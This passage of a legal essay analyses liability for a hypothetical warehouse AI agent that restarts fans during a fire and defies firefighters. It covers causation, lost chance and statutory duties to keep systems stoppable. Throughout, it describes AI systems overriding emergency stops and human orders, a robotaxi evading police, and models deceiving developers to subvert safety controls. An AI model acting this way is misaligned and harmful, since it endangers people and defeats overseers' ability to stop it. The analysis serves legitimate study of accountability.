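In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes strict liability for defective products, but it is uncertain whether the Act covers software supplied without a physical object. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened on 8 October 2026, proposes to include software and AI systems however they are delivered, and to create a rebuttable presumption of defect where evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, so a family suing over a fire before then would have to argue over whether the Act's current wording covers the software.

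### Defective design in the United States

US product liability is mostly state law. Many states use a risk-utility test for design defects, under which a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the Restatement (Third), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. California also lets a claimant rely on what ordinary consumers expect, and in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) its Supreme Court made the manufacturer prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks.

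The family can propose an obvious alternative design for the warehouse agent, a latching emergency stop like those on much industrial machinery. After such a stop, the machine stays off until a person resets the control, and resetting it does not start the machine.

Some invented costs show how a jury might weigh this. At the earlier rates of 30 interferences a year and one injury per 50 interferences, the developer should expect 0.6 injuries a year, which would cost $3 million at $5 million per injury. Latching controls cost $400,000 to install and ruin $500,000 of stock a year by occasionally leaving the fans off when they should be on. A design without latching controls would easily fail the test. The result could be different if leaving the fans off by mistake also released toxic fumes, because the jury would have to count injuries from both designs.

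A test of this kind is close to negligence, except that it concerns whether the design was reasonable rather than whether the designers were. The rule is much stricter for manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that inadequate training data should be treated as a manufacturing defect. That would help a family who could show that the agent's training data included too few fires. But a manufacturing defect normally affects particular items that were made incorrectly, while every copy of the agent has the same training.

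Two New York cases bear on version 2. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the manufacturer was not liable for the injury that followed. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the court allowed a claim over a forklift whose maker had designed the overhead guard to be removable. A setting that lets a customer exclude the fire service looks more like the removable guard, because the developer built it in.

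It is also unclear whether software counts as a product. The Restatement (Third) starts from tangible property and extends the term to things sufficiently like it. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeal court decided that an algorithm for assessing criminal defendants was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida federal judge allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The warehouse family has a stronger argument than the claimants in either case, because their complaint concerns a machine that moved smoke. But a developer that supplies only a cloud service would probably still dispute that it supplied a product.

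Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, *S. 2937* (2025), in the US Senate on 29 September 2025. As introduced, the bill would treat every AI system as a product and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court. A developer that had "exercised all possible care" would still be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts with deployers to limit their liability unreasonably.

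To prove a design defect, the claimant would have to show a reasonable alternative design, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A family in version 4 might try that exception, though they would hardly need it because they could propose the latching switch as the alternative. The bill does not make clear whether a family suing under the strict rule must propose an alternative, because the requirement refers to the claim for careless design and the strict claim is in a separate paragraph.

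The deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise, the court would dismiss the deployer from the case at its request if the developer was a party and could pay.

### California's bar on the autonomy defence

California has addressed a narrower problem by barring defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule, enacted by Assembly Bill 316 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, took effect on 1 January 2026 and would bind both the developer and the logistics company.

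No court had accepted or rejected such a defence. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), calls the measure "largely preemptive". TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the measure would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and user error. That objection seems wrong about the final text, which expressly allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A claimant must still prove negligence, a defective product or some other recognised wrong.

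The logistics company in version 2 could therefore still argue that the developer should have supplied an override for firefighters. In the analysis's own example, a navigation company makes a similar argument against a carmaker that left out a manual override.

The boundary is less clear in version 3, where the developer can't tell the jury that the agent acted on its own but can argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent recognising a fire officer's order and defying it. Both arguments may rest on the same testimony. The analysis describes the bill as barring the claim that an AI system acted unforeseeably, but the statute still allows evidence on foreseeability, and a court would have to follow the statute. AB 316 is therefore likely to matter most where a developer foresaw the general danger and wants to blame the agent for the particular decision.

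### Employees and animals

Some scholars want companies to be liable for their AI agents as they are for their employees. The argument is strongest where an agent has replaced a person, because it would be odd if a logistics company could avoid liability for a night watchman's actions by replacing him with software.

An employer is liable when an employee makes a "detour", a minor departure from the job, but not when he goes on a "frolic" of his own. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) relates this distinction, along with strict product liability, to "autonomous drift", in which an agent changes its intermediate goals or takes steps without checking with its user. A court would use the log to find where the agent left the task its user had authorised.

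The restart in version 3 shows how hard that point can be to find. It looks like drift because nobody approved it, but a watchman who restarted the fans to save his employer's stock would be doing the employer's business badly, and the employer would probably be liable even if it had forbidden him to do so. Liability for the restart therefore depends on whether the court asks who approved it or whose interests it served. The second question seems fairer to an injured outsider like the worker, who had no say in what the company authorised.

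Vicarious liability does not currently extend to AI in English law. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* notes that an employer can still be liable if an employee uses AI negligently. That would cover an overseer who carelessly ignored an alarm, but Parliament would have to legislate to make employers vicariously liable for what the AI agent itself does.

Animal law is a model for liability when the wrongdoer is not a person. At common law, the keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for the harm it does, while the keeper of a dog is strictly liable only if he knew it was dangerous. Many US states have replaced the rule for dogs with statutes that make owners liable for a first bite. The Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, has drawn on dog law in a framework for AI.

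Under the older dog rule, the difference between versions 3 and 4 is knowledge, because the 12 failed drills resemble 12 earlier bites. English law has refined the rule to one that fits an agent that obeys except in a fire. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened three horses, which broke out of their field and hit a car. The keepers had not been careless, but they knew that horses may bolt when they panic. The House of Lords held them strictly liable by three votes to two, although bolting is normal for frightened horses.

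The comparison with animal law fails on who should pay. Animal law places liability mainly on the keeper, who can hold the lead or mend the fence. The warehouse agent's keeper is the logistics company, which can't retrain it, but the developer, which resembles a breeder, can quickly change every agent it has sold. In most US states, workers' compensation law would also protect the logistics company from the family's claim.

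### Weil's proposal for uninsurable risks

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for harms from advanced AI systems that their developers can't reliably control. Developing and using such systems would be treated as abnormally dangerous, like blasting. He also wants courts to award punitive damages for risks too large to insure, without requiring malice or recklessness.

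Weil reasons that a developer can't pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or leave no court to sue in, so ordinary damages can't make it take that risk seriously. He would add the amount that courts couldn't collect to the damages for smaller accidents that arise from the same kind of failure.

Suppose an agent injures ten people a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster, of which the developer and its insurers could pay $1 billion. The expected loss that nobody would pay is

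0.001 × $49 billion = $49 million a year.

Spread over the ten injuries, this adds $4.9 million in punitive damages to each.

The arithmetic is correct, but a jury has no reliable way to estimate the 1 in 1,000 chance. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the extra payment should be $49,000. The proposal would also need a change in the law, since punitive damages now usually require at least conscious disregard of safety, as in the award against Tesla.

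The warehouse agent also fits the first part of the proposal poorly. US courts usually treat an activity as abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, only if it is uncommon and stays highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. A latching switch would remove most of the danger here. Agents that break out of test environments and attack other companies' systems fit Weil's argument better, because their developers have had trouble containing them and the possible losses are much larger.

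### Over-caution, insurance and open models

Strict liability should improve safety most where judges can't see what a developer could have done differently. In a negligence case, a court may notice a missing off switch but overlook the choice of whether to train the agent for another month, or whether to sell it to chemical warehouses at all. A developer that pays for every injury its agent causes has a reason to consider those choices itself.

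Herbosch doubts that AI needs a new regime. He argues that AI largely resembles traditional products and calls for targeted refinements where systems are complex or opaque, or where people other than the developer receive much of the benefit. If the agent prevents fires that would have spread to neighbouring houses, the neighbours gain but do not pay the developer. Making the developer liable for all the harm when it receives only part of the benefit could keep a useful agent off the market. This is a reason to be careful with Weil's additional damages, but a weaker reason to leave the worker's family to bear the loss.

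A developer might also respond by making its agent obey anyone who tells it to stop, which would let saboteurs stop it too. The Directive partly corrects for this, because a developer remains liable if an outsider exploits a security weakness that makes the product defective. The developer would then have to pay for injuries caused when its agent obeys a false order as well as when it ignores a genuine one, so it would do best to reduce both errors, perhaps by giving the fire service credentials.

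Liability for AI agents is hard to insure. An insurer can cover 200 warehouses cheaply if their fires are unrelated, because premiums from the rest pay for the one that burns. But a single faulty update could make an AI agent unsafe in all 200 on the same night. Insurers also have few past claims from which to set a price. If they refuse cover, strict liability may leave a victim's family with a claim against an insolvent start-up.

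Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. The European Union lets governments set up compensation schemes, preferably without public funds, for cases where nobody is liable or the liable company has no money. A levy on AI developers could pay for such a scheme, though a flat levy would charge careful and careless developers the same amount.

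Another objection is that strict liability might discourage developers from publishing open models, because they can't recall or repair the copies people download. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and puts the liability on a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product. This is sensible for the warehouse, because the company selling the agent can test it in a fire drill before connecting it to any fans. It is less clear what should happen when a large company gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services, since the exemption covers only non-commercial supply and a free product can still be supplied commercially.

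### What remains for knowledge and recklessness

If strict liability compensates the family either way, the difference between versions 3 and 4 is largely unimportant for compensation. One advantage is that, as in the earlier testing example, a developer that pays whether or not it knew about a fault can save money by finding and repairing it, as long as it doesn't also face punitive damages for what it learned.

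But strict liability only puts a price on harm. Suppose latching switches cost $4 million a year instead of $0.5 million, while the expected injuries still cost $3 million. A developer comparing the two figures could leave the agent as it was and pay each injured person's family. Under the US risk-utility test it might not even have to pay, because a jury could find the design reasonable. Many people would accept this for a remote risk of a minor injury, but not for an agent that the developer knows will override fire officers. Forbidding such a sale, rather than charging for it, requires penalties that are not simply the cost of the harm, and those penalties should depend on what people knew.

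The line between negligence and recklessness matters most here, since recklessness is generally enough for punitive damages and for many crimes. The line between recklessness and knowledge matters less. It can decide whether an American worker may sue an employer that workers' compensation would otherwise protect, and whether a prosecutor can use an offence such as knowingly blocking an emergency vehicle. It can also affect who pays. California, for example, does not allow insurance for a wilful act, so a developer that deliberately caused harm might have to pay from its own funds. If it has none, proving that the harm was deliberate could leave the family worse off.

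## Causation and the division of responsibility

Under strict liability, the worker's family does not have to prove fault, but they must still prove that the interference caused his death. Under the but-for test, a defendant is liable only for harm that would not have happened without its wrongful conduct. This test is easy to apply in most accidents. For example, a pedestrian hit by a car would have walked home if the car had missed. When an AI system blocks a rescue, the answer depends on what the rescue would have achieved, which nobody knows because the system prevented it.

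### What the blocked rescue would have achieved

Suppose experts agree that the worker would have had a 60 per cent chance of surviving if the fans had stayed off and the crew had reached him promptly. The restart and the nine-minute delay reduced that chance to 35 per cent. The family does not win just because 60 is more than 50, since the 60 per cent figure does not take into account that he died.

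Imagine 100 workers in his position. With a prompt rescue, 40 of them die, and with the delay, 65 do. If delay never saves anyone, the same 40 die either way and the delay kills the other 25. The worker belongs to the group of 65, so the probability that the delay killed him is

25 / 65 ≈ 0.38, or 38 per cent.

The claim fails on the balance of probabilities. A manslaughter prosecution would also fail, but a charge of obstructing the fire crew would not depend on what caused the death.

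A claim succeeds only if the delay more than doubled the risk of death. The worker's risk started at 40 per cent, so the delay would have to raise it above 80 per cent. If it rose to 79 per cent, the family would receive nothing, and at 81 per cent they would receive full damages.

The assumption that delay never helps favours the defendants. A crew that rushed in might have opened a door and fed the fire, so some workers might have survived only because the crew came late. The delay must then have killed more than 25 others to produce the same totals. If it saved 8, it killed 33, and the family's figure rises to 33/65, or 51 per cent. A developer that argues that a fast rescue would have been dangerous could therefore prove the family's case, unless it also persuades the experts to lower their 60 per cent estimate.

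In a negligence claim, the family must also show that proper care would have prevented the interference. Suppose in version 4 the developer could have made a repair that prevents three quarters of such failures. The chance that the missing repair caused the death is then only 0.75 × 0.38, or about 29 per cent. Strict liability largely avoids this step, because the family must show that the defect caused the death, not that a repair would have prevented it.

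### Damages for a lost chance

Some courts soften the all-or-nothing rule by awarding damages for the lost chance of survival. If the death is worth $4 million in damages, there are two main ways to calculate the award:

- Subtraction: (0.60 − 0.35) × $4 million = $1.0 million
- Ratio: (0.25 / 0.65) × $4 million ≈ $1.54 million

Almost all American courts that make such awards use subtraction, according to Pressman's *Probabilistic Tort Law* (2026), and recent drafts of the Restatement (Third) take the same approach. Pressman prefers the ratio, as do the law professors Robert Rhee and Kenneth Simons. Their argument is stronger. In the group of 100 workers, the delay kills 25 and so causes $100 million of harm, but 65 families can sue over a death. Subtraction would make the defendant pay them $65 million in total, while the ratio would make it pay the full $100 million.

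A 2015 survey cited by Pressman found that 24 US states had accepted some version of the doctrine and 17 had rejected it. The states that accept it confine it to medical malpractice. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court allowed a claim over a doctor's negligence that had deprived a patient of a less than even chance of surviving cancer. Another Massachusetts case from that year, *Renzi v. Paredes*, is closer to the warehouse fire. Negligence raised the patient's risk from 42 to 70 per cent, and she received partial damages. Pressman notes that some courts wrongly assume the doctrine applies only to people who were already more likely than not to die, which would exclude both her and the worker.

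English courts refuse lost-chance claims for physical injury. *McGregor on Damages* (McGregor, 2009) explains that in *Hotson*, a hospital's late diagnosis took away a schoolboy's 25 per cent chance of avoiding a permanent disability, and he recovered nothing for it. In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake cut a cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 per cent, according to the law firm CMS. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two, for reasons that *Ghost of a chance* (Black) criticises. Lord Nicholls, who dissented, began his opinion by observing that the question had divided courts throughout the common law world. English law does compensate other lost chances. In *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), a woman recovered damages because the organiser of a beauty contest had not told her in time that she was a semi-finalist. French courts accept lost-chance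 claims much more widely, including for injuries.

A warehouse fire isn't medical treatment, so even in Massachusetts the family would have to ask the court to extend a rule that covers medical cases. The precedents outside medicine are discouraging. In *Marder v. Searle*, a contraceptive device had raised the risk of a disease from 3 per cent to at most 5.7 per cent, just short of double, and the claimant received nothing.

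Pressman would apply the doctrine to every kind of accident, but he would also reduce awards to people who can prove causation. If the delay had left the worker a 15 per cent chance of survival, the probability that it killed him would be 45/85, or 53 per cent. The family would receive $4 million under the present rule and about $2.1 million under Pressman's.

The case for extending the doctrine to rescues seems strong even without the second half of his proposal. Like a patient, a person awaiting rescue is already in danger before the defendant does anything wrong, and help offers only a chance of survival. Without the doctrine, a developer whose agent regularly delays rescues but never doubles anyone's risk would pay for none of the deaths those delays cause.

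### Rescues at sea

Maritime law is more favorable to claimants. On the night of 8 December 1958, the seaman Robert Gardner did not appear for his watch on a ship passing the Florida Keys. Nobody had seen him for more than five hours. The master had the ship searched and alerted the Coast Guard, but sailed on, although turning back would have delayed the ship by half a day at most. The trial judge found that Gardner was already beyond rescue when the crew noticed he was missing.

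The Fourth Circuit (1962) reversed that decision, holding that a claimant proves causation by showing that the master's inaction destroyed a reasonable possibility of rescue. The majority added that his inaction had eliminated any evidence of whether a search would have worked, which other courts had treated as reason enough to hold a wrongdoer responsible. The dissenting judge accepted the legal principle but thought the evidence showed no reasonable possibility of finding Gardner.

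On the warehouse figures, the four rules produce very different results:

| Rule | Award if full damages are $4 million |
|---|---|
| Ordinary but-for test | Nothing |
| Loss of chance, subtraction | $1.0 million |
| Loss of chance, ratio | About $1.54 million |
| *Gardner* | $4 million |

The family could not simply rely on the last rule, because it comes from a ship's special duty to its crew, and the master in Gardner never attempted a search, whereas the fire crew reached the worker late. The point about evidence applies more easily to the warehouse. A company whose system turned the rescuers back shouldn't benefit from the resulting uncertainty about what they would have achieved. A court or legislature could require the company to prove that the worker would have died anyway, much as the EU presumes causation for some defective products.

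*Reyes v. Vantage Steamship* (1980, available from Justia), another maritime case, would help the family show a breach of duty. The ship lacked a line-throwing rocket that Coast Guard rules required. Crews seldom use these rockets to save people in the water, but the judges thought it was enough that this crew might have done so. By the same reasoning, a company that left out a legally required override for firefighters could not defend itself by saying that firefighters rarely use one.

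### The fire, the overseer who froze and the wrong console

Defendants will also say that something else caused the death. A later event frees an earlier wrongdoer from liability only if it is so unusual, or so deliberate, that the law treats it as the real cause. Under the Massachusetts jury instructions on *Loss of Chance*, for example, a patient who misses a routine follow-up visit does not break the causal chain between the doctor's negligence and the harm, because doctors should expect patients to miss appointments.

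The fire was already burning when the agent restarted the fans, so it does not count as a later event. It would have killed 40 of the 100 workers anyway, but it does not excuse the other 25 deaths, because buildings need emergency stops for events such as fires.

Suppose the overseer could have cut the power to the fans but froze when the alarms went off. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2019) reviews decades of research on why this happens. People who mostly watch an automated system pay less attention to it and lose the skills they need to take over, and they perform badly when they suddenly have to. A developer that relies on an overseer to correct its agent should expect her to freeze sometimes. If instead she understood the danger and chose to leave the fans on to save the stock, a court might well find that her decision broke the chain of causation.

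Suppose a fire officer ran to the wrong console and switched off the lights. Courts seldom let the person who created a danger blame a rescuer for an ordinary mistake made under pressure. The mistake may even be evidence against whoever designed the consoles. Elish describes how operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off emergency pumps in 1979 because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and the tank from which they inferred it stayed full.

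A fire service can also share the liability. In *Capital & Counties v. Hampshire* (1997), a fire officer ordered the sprinklers in a burning building turned off, and the English Court of Appeal held the fire authority liable because his order had made matters worse. In *United States v. Gavagan*, a sea rescue came too late, and the judges blamed the officials directing it from shore rather than the crews of the rescue vessels.

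Finally, the developer might argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation. Dickinson Wright reports that California now bars that defence and that a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar one in 2024. In that case, Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own wrong answer. The tribunal held the airline to what the chatbot had told the customer.

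### Dividing responsibility for the warehouse fire

If more than one party contributed to the interference, a court has to compare them. It helps to ask who could have prevented the interference, who knew about the danger, and who profited from the system. The answer to the last question is much the same in every version. The developer earns a fee, the logistics company saves the cost of a night watchman, and the overseer draws a wage. That is a good reason to make the companies pay instead of the overseer, but it does not help much in choosing between the companies.

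| Version | Who could have prevented the interference or failure | Who knew | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer, by making the agent leave a stopped fan off; the logistics company, by maintaining the link | Nobody, unless an alarm reached the overseer | Split between the companies |
| 2 | The logistics company, by listing the fire service; the developer, by building in access for it | The manager, who knew that only staff were on the list | Logistics company |
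| 3 | The developer, by testing the agent and fitting a latching stop | Nobody at either company | Developer |
| 4 | The developer, by acting on the drill results | The developer's staff | Developer, by a wide margin |

Other facts could change these shares. If the logistics company in version 3 had told the agent to protect the stock at all costs, the company would share the blame for the restart. If the developer in version 4 had disclosed the 12 failed drills and the logistics company had bought the agent anyway, both would have known about the failures. In every version, the overseer's share should be small unless she saw the problem and had a working way to stop it.

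*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing responsibility according to control, using five levels of autonomy for AI agents. The user is mainly responsible at the bottom two levels. At the top level, where an agent decides and acts with little human involvement, developers and providers bear more of the liability. The scheme is based on British law on self-driving cars, under which the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. It works well for version 3 but badly for version 2, where a highly autonomous agent turned away the fire officer because a manager had told it to. A court would do better to ask who controlled the particular decision than how autonomous the agent was overall.

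Yao observes that public debate tends to blame either the user or the company that built the system, although accident law has long divided liability among several parties. The two main approaches are joint and several liability and proportionate liability. Under the first, the claimant can collect the full damages from any liable defendant, which must then recover the other defendants' shares from them. Under the second, each defendant pays only its own share.

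Suppose the family proves causation in full, and the court assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the developer, 30 per cent to the logistics company and 10 per cent to the overseer. The developer is insolvent. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the whole $4 million from the logistics company, whose $2.4 million claim against the developer is worthless. Under proportionate liability, the family receives at most $1.6 million.

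Joint and several liability makes a wrongdoer bear the risk that another wrongdoer can't pay, which seems fairer than leaving it with the victim. But it can make a rich company that was 5 per cent at fault pay all the compensation. English law accepts this where several parties cause one indivisible harm. Many US states have moved towards proportionate shares. Florida is one of them, so Tesla owed only its third of the compensation in *Benavides*. California compromises by making defendants jointly liable for financial losses but only proportionately liable for losses such as pain and grief.

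In some American states, the jury can assign a share of the fault to an employer that workers' compensation law prevents the family from suing. Proportionate liability then reduces the family's damages by that share.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can serve as a *moral* crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, they absorb the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, and so protect the technology's reputation. After Three Mile Island, newspapers reported "human error" and said less about the design of the control room or the managers who had ignored problems with clogged filters. News reports also concentrated on the pilots after the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, even though the stall warning had stopped when the aircraft's angle became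 extreme and sounded again each time a pilot began to correct it.

Human operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. People blamed the manufacturer, partly because the technicians had no way of knowing what had gone wrong and partly because months of investigation came before the publicity.

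Elish was writing mainly about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but one of her examples later led to a criminal conviction. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking for when its own software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down, and police said she had probably been streaming a television show. Within days, the Tempe police chief said that Uber was unlikely to be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

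Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez, the safety driver, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Federal accident investigators had meanwhile given her inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of its safety drivers.

The crumple zone only partly explains this outcome. Vasquez could have braked, and watching the road was her job. A television show was a poor excuse for not doing it. But Uber created a job that people are known to do badly and removed a safeguard that might have compensated. The unfairness is less that she was convicted than that the people who made those decisions faced no comparable consequence. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, so Vasquez bore the criminal blame but not the financial cost.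 The car had not resisted a human command, so this was not a case of interference.

There is a case for holding overseers responsible as well. An overseer may be the only person who can stop a system in time, and if she faces no consequences for ignoring her duties, the company's safety plan may not work in practice. She may also know things that the developer does not, such as that people are still in the building. Her responsibility should be limited to her own neglect and should depend on whether she had the information, authority, time and training to step in. Punishment can deter an overseer from using her phone on duty, but it can't keep her alert after six uneventful hours in front of a dozen screens.

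English employers are vicariously liable for careless staff but not for AI agents, which gives the family an awkward reason to blame the employee. In version 3, nobody at the logistics company knew what the agent would do, so the easiest way to hold the company liable may be to prove that she ignored an alarm. The company or its insurer would normally pay, but the court would name her as the person at fault.

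### What contracts can shift

Contract terms that make the business customer responsible for the AI's mistakes, like those Dickinson Wright report, can stop the logistics company from suing the developer over its burnt stock. If the contract includes an indemnity (a promise to cover the other party's losses), the logistics company may also have to reimburse the developer for any damages the developer owes the family. Neither kind of term reduces what the family may claim from the developer.

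English law does not let a business use a contract to exclude its liability for negligently causing death, but a contract can determine which business pays the compensation. In *Thompson v. T. Lohan* (1987), a company had hired out an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man at a quarry. The Court of Appeal enforced a clause that transferred the cost of compensation from the excavator's owner to the company that had hired it, because the man's widow received her compensation either way.

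In the United States, an indemnity can also undo part of the workers' compensation bargain. If the family wins $4 million from the developer, many states let the developer recover that sum from the logistics company, provided that the employer expressly agreed to this in the contract. The employer then pays the full amount, even though the developer is the company that could have retrained the agent.

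Indemnities from customers weaken the main reason for making developers liable, because a developer that can pass every claim to its customers gains little from repairing a fault. Large customers may negotiate better terms or demand proof of testing, but a firm with one warehouse probably can't. An indemnity also protects the developer only if the customer can pay. If a logistics company goes bankrupt after a warehouse fire, for example, the developer must bear the loss itself.

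### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that responsibility for what a machine does sometimes cannot be fully divided among people and companies. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if that person can control the machine and predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning changes the rules by which it acts, so its maker and its user gradually lose that ability. Neither can then be fairly blamed for what it does, and the machine cannot be blamed instead. Matthias thought that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

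Version 3 is the best example, because nobody chose or expected the agent's apparent reason for restarting the fans. But the developer chose to sell the agent for use in a building full of solvents, even though it could not fully predict the agent's behaviour. People who keep tigers can't predict when one will attack, which is a reason to blame them for careless fencing. Developers also had a general warning of the danger from published experiments.

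Daniel Tigard objects more broadly in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that holding someone responsible can mean several things, including demanding an explanation or requiring them to put things right, and that these practices are flexible enough to cope with unpredictable technology. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), agree that the problem is not a single gap but think there are several real ones. Having no one to blame is a different problem from having no one who must explain to the public what happened, and each needs its own remedy.

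Elish summarises an explanation that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave in 1996. Nissenbaum argued that responsibility for software disappears because many people work on it, because they treat bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, and because companies claim ownership of programs without accepting liability for them. These causes can all arise with software that does not learn, and people can change all of them.

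Matthias is most persuasive about punishment. Strict liability can ensure that the family receives compensation, and a duty to investigate can give them an explanation. Yet if the developer in version 3 tested carefully and the logistics company trained its staff well, perhaps nobody deserves to be convicted. The law already accepts this outcome when a well-maintained machine fails without warning. The greater danger is that, after a death, the public and prosecutors will want someone to blame anyway and will choose the night-shift overseer.

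## Duties to keep AI systems stoppable, and the fault standards in current bills

Even if nobody deserves to be convicted over the worker's death, a company may have broken a rule requiring it to keep its system stoppable. Such rules apply before anyone is hurt, and a regulator can often enforce them without proving what anyone knew.

### Stopping rules already in law

Few such rules exist for AI. Perez examined forty instruments, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own safety policies, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Four of the seven apply to a service or its use, for example by letting a regulator suspend a chatbot service. Only laws in the EU, South Korea and Vietnam provide for stopping an AI system while it is running. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's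 lives or bodies. But the government can only recommend that developers build in a way to shut systems down, and a company may refuse a request for good cause.

Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents from a database of reported AI harms. A system resisted being stopped in only two of them. A Cruise robotaxi drove away from a San Francisco police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Because the database omits unreported incidents, it can't show how rare resistance is.

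Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to give overseers a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers health or safety. Perez points out that no public authority may press the button. The fire officer couldn't rely on these articles either, because the button is for the deployer's own overseer.

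The EU has postponed these duties until at least December 2027. Fines can then reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act treats intention and negligence as factors in setting a fine, but the EU's highest court may require at least negligence for any fine, as it did in 2023 under data protection law, which has similar wording. The warehouse agent may not count as high-risk, because the list of standalone high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in private warehouses.

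Machinery law suits the warehouse better, although it was not written for software that resists being stopped. Under the EU's Machinery Directive, most machines must have a latching emergency stop. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself only if that does not create a hazard. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Directive from 20 January 2027, keeps these rules and adds some for machines whose behaviour evolves. People must be able to correct such a machine at all times, and it must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.

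An agent that restarts fans during a fire after somebody has pressed the emergency stop seems to violate the rule in versions 1, 3 and 4, whatever its log contains. The right defendant is harder to identify, because the fan maker may have sold a compliant machine that the logistics company later connected to the agent. Under the new Regulation, a business that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, so the outcome could depend on who connected the machine to the agent and how much that changed the risk.

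California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies that train frontier models (the largest general-purpose models) to report incidents, but not to stop systems. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or disclose it within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026), such incidents include a loss of control that results in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert safety controls. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but injured people cannot sue over the failure.

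If the warehouse agent ran on a frontier model, the company that trained the model might have to report the death, assuming it heard about the fire. Nobody would have had to report the 12 failed drills in version 4, because they injured no one and the category for deception excludes tests designed to bring it out.

### When a breach proves negligence

A worker's family can use a breach of one of these rules to help prove negligence, although they do not receive any fine for it. In most US states, a defendant that breaks a safety statute without an excuse is automatically negligent ("negligence per se") if the statute was meant to prevent this type of accident and to protect people like the victim. Other states treat the breach as evidence of negligence or, like California, presume negligence but let the defendant rebut it. The family does not have to show that anyone knew about the breach.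 Courts accept some excuses, such as a reasonable attempt to comply or greater danger from obeying the rule than from breaking it.

English courts ask whether Parliament intended to let injured people sue for the breach of a statutory duty itself. For most workplace safety regulations, Parliament removed that right in 2013, so an injured employee has to prove negligence and can use the breach only as evidence. German law allows a claim for culpable breach of a statute meant to protect other people.

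A claim based on a breach of statute can fail, even when the breach is obvious, if the statute was meant to prevent a different kind of harm. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a storm washed a customer's sheep off the deck of a ship. The shipowner had broken a rule that required pens for the animals, and pens would have saved them. The claim failed because the rule was meant to stop disease from spreading.

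A statute about catastrophic AI risk could fail to help the worker's family in the same way. SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as an incident that kills at least 50 people, involves chemical or biological weapons, or causes losses of over $1 billion through theft or damage. A judge could decide that its reporting rules were not written to prevent a single death in a warehouse. The family would also struggle to prove causation, since a late report about the fire can't have caused the fire. Article 14 of the AI Act would help them more, because its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health and safety.

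### The AI Kill Switch Act

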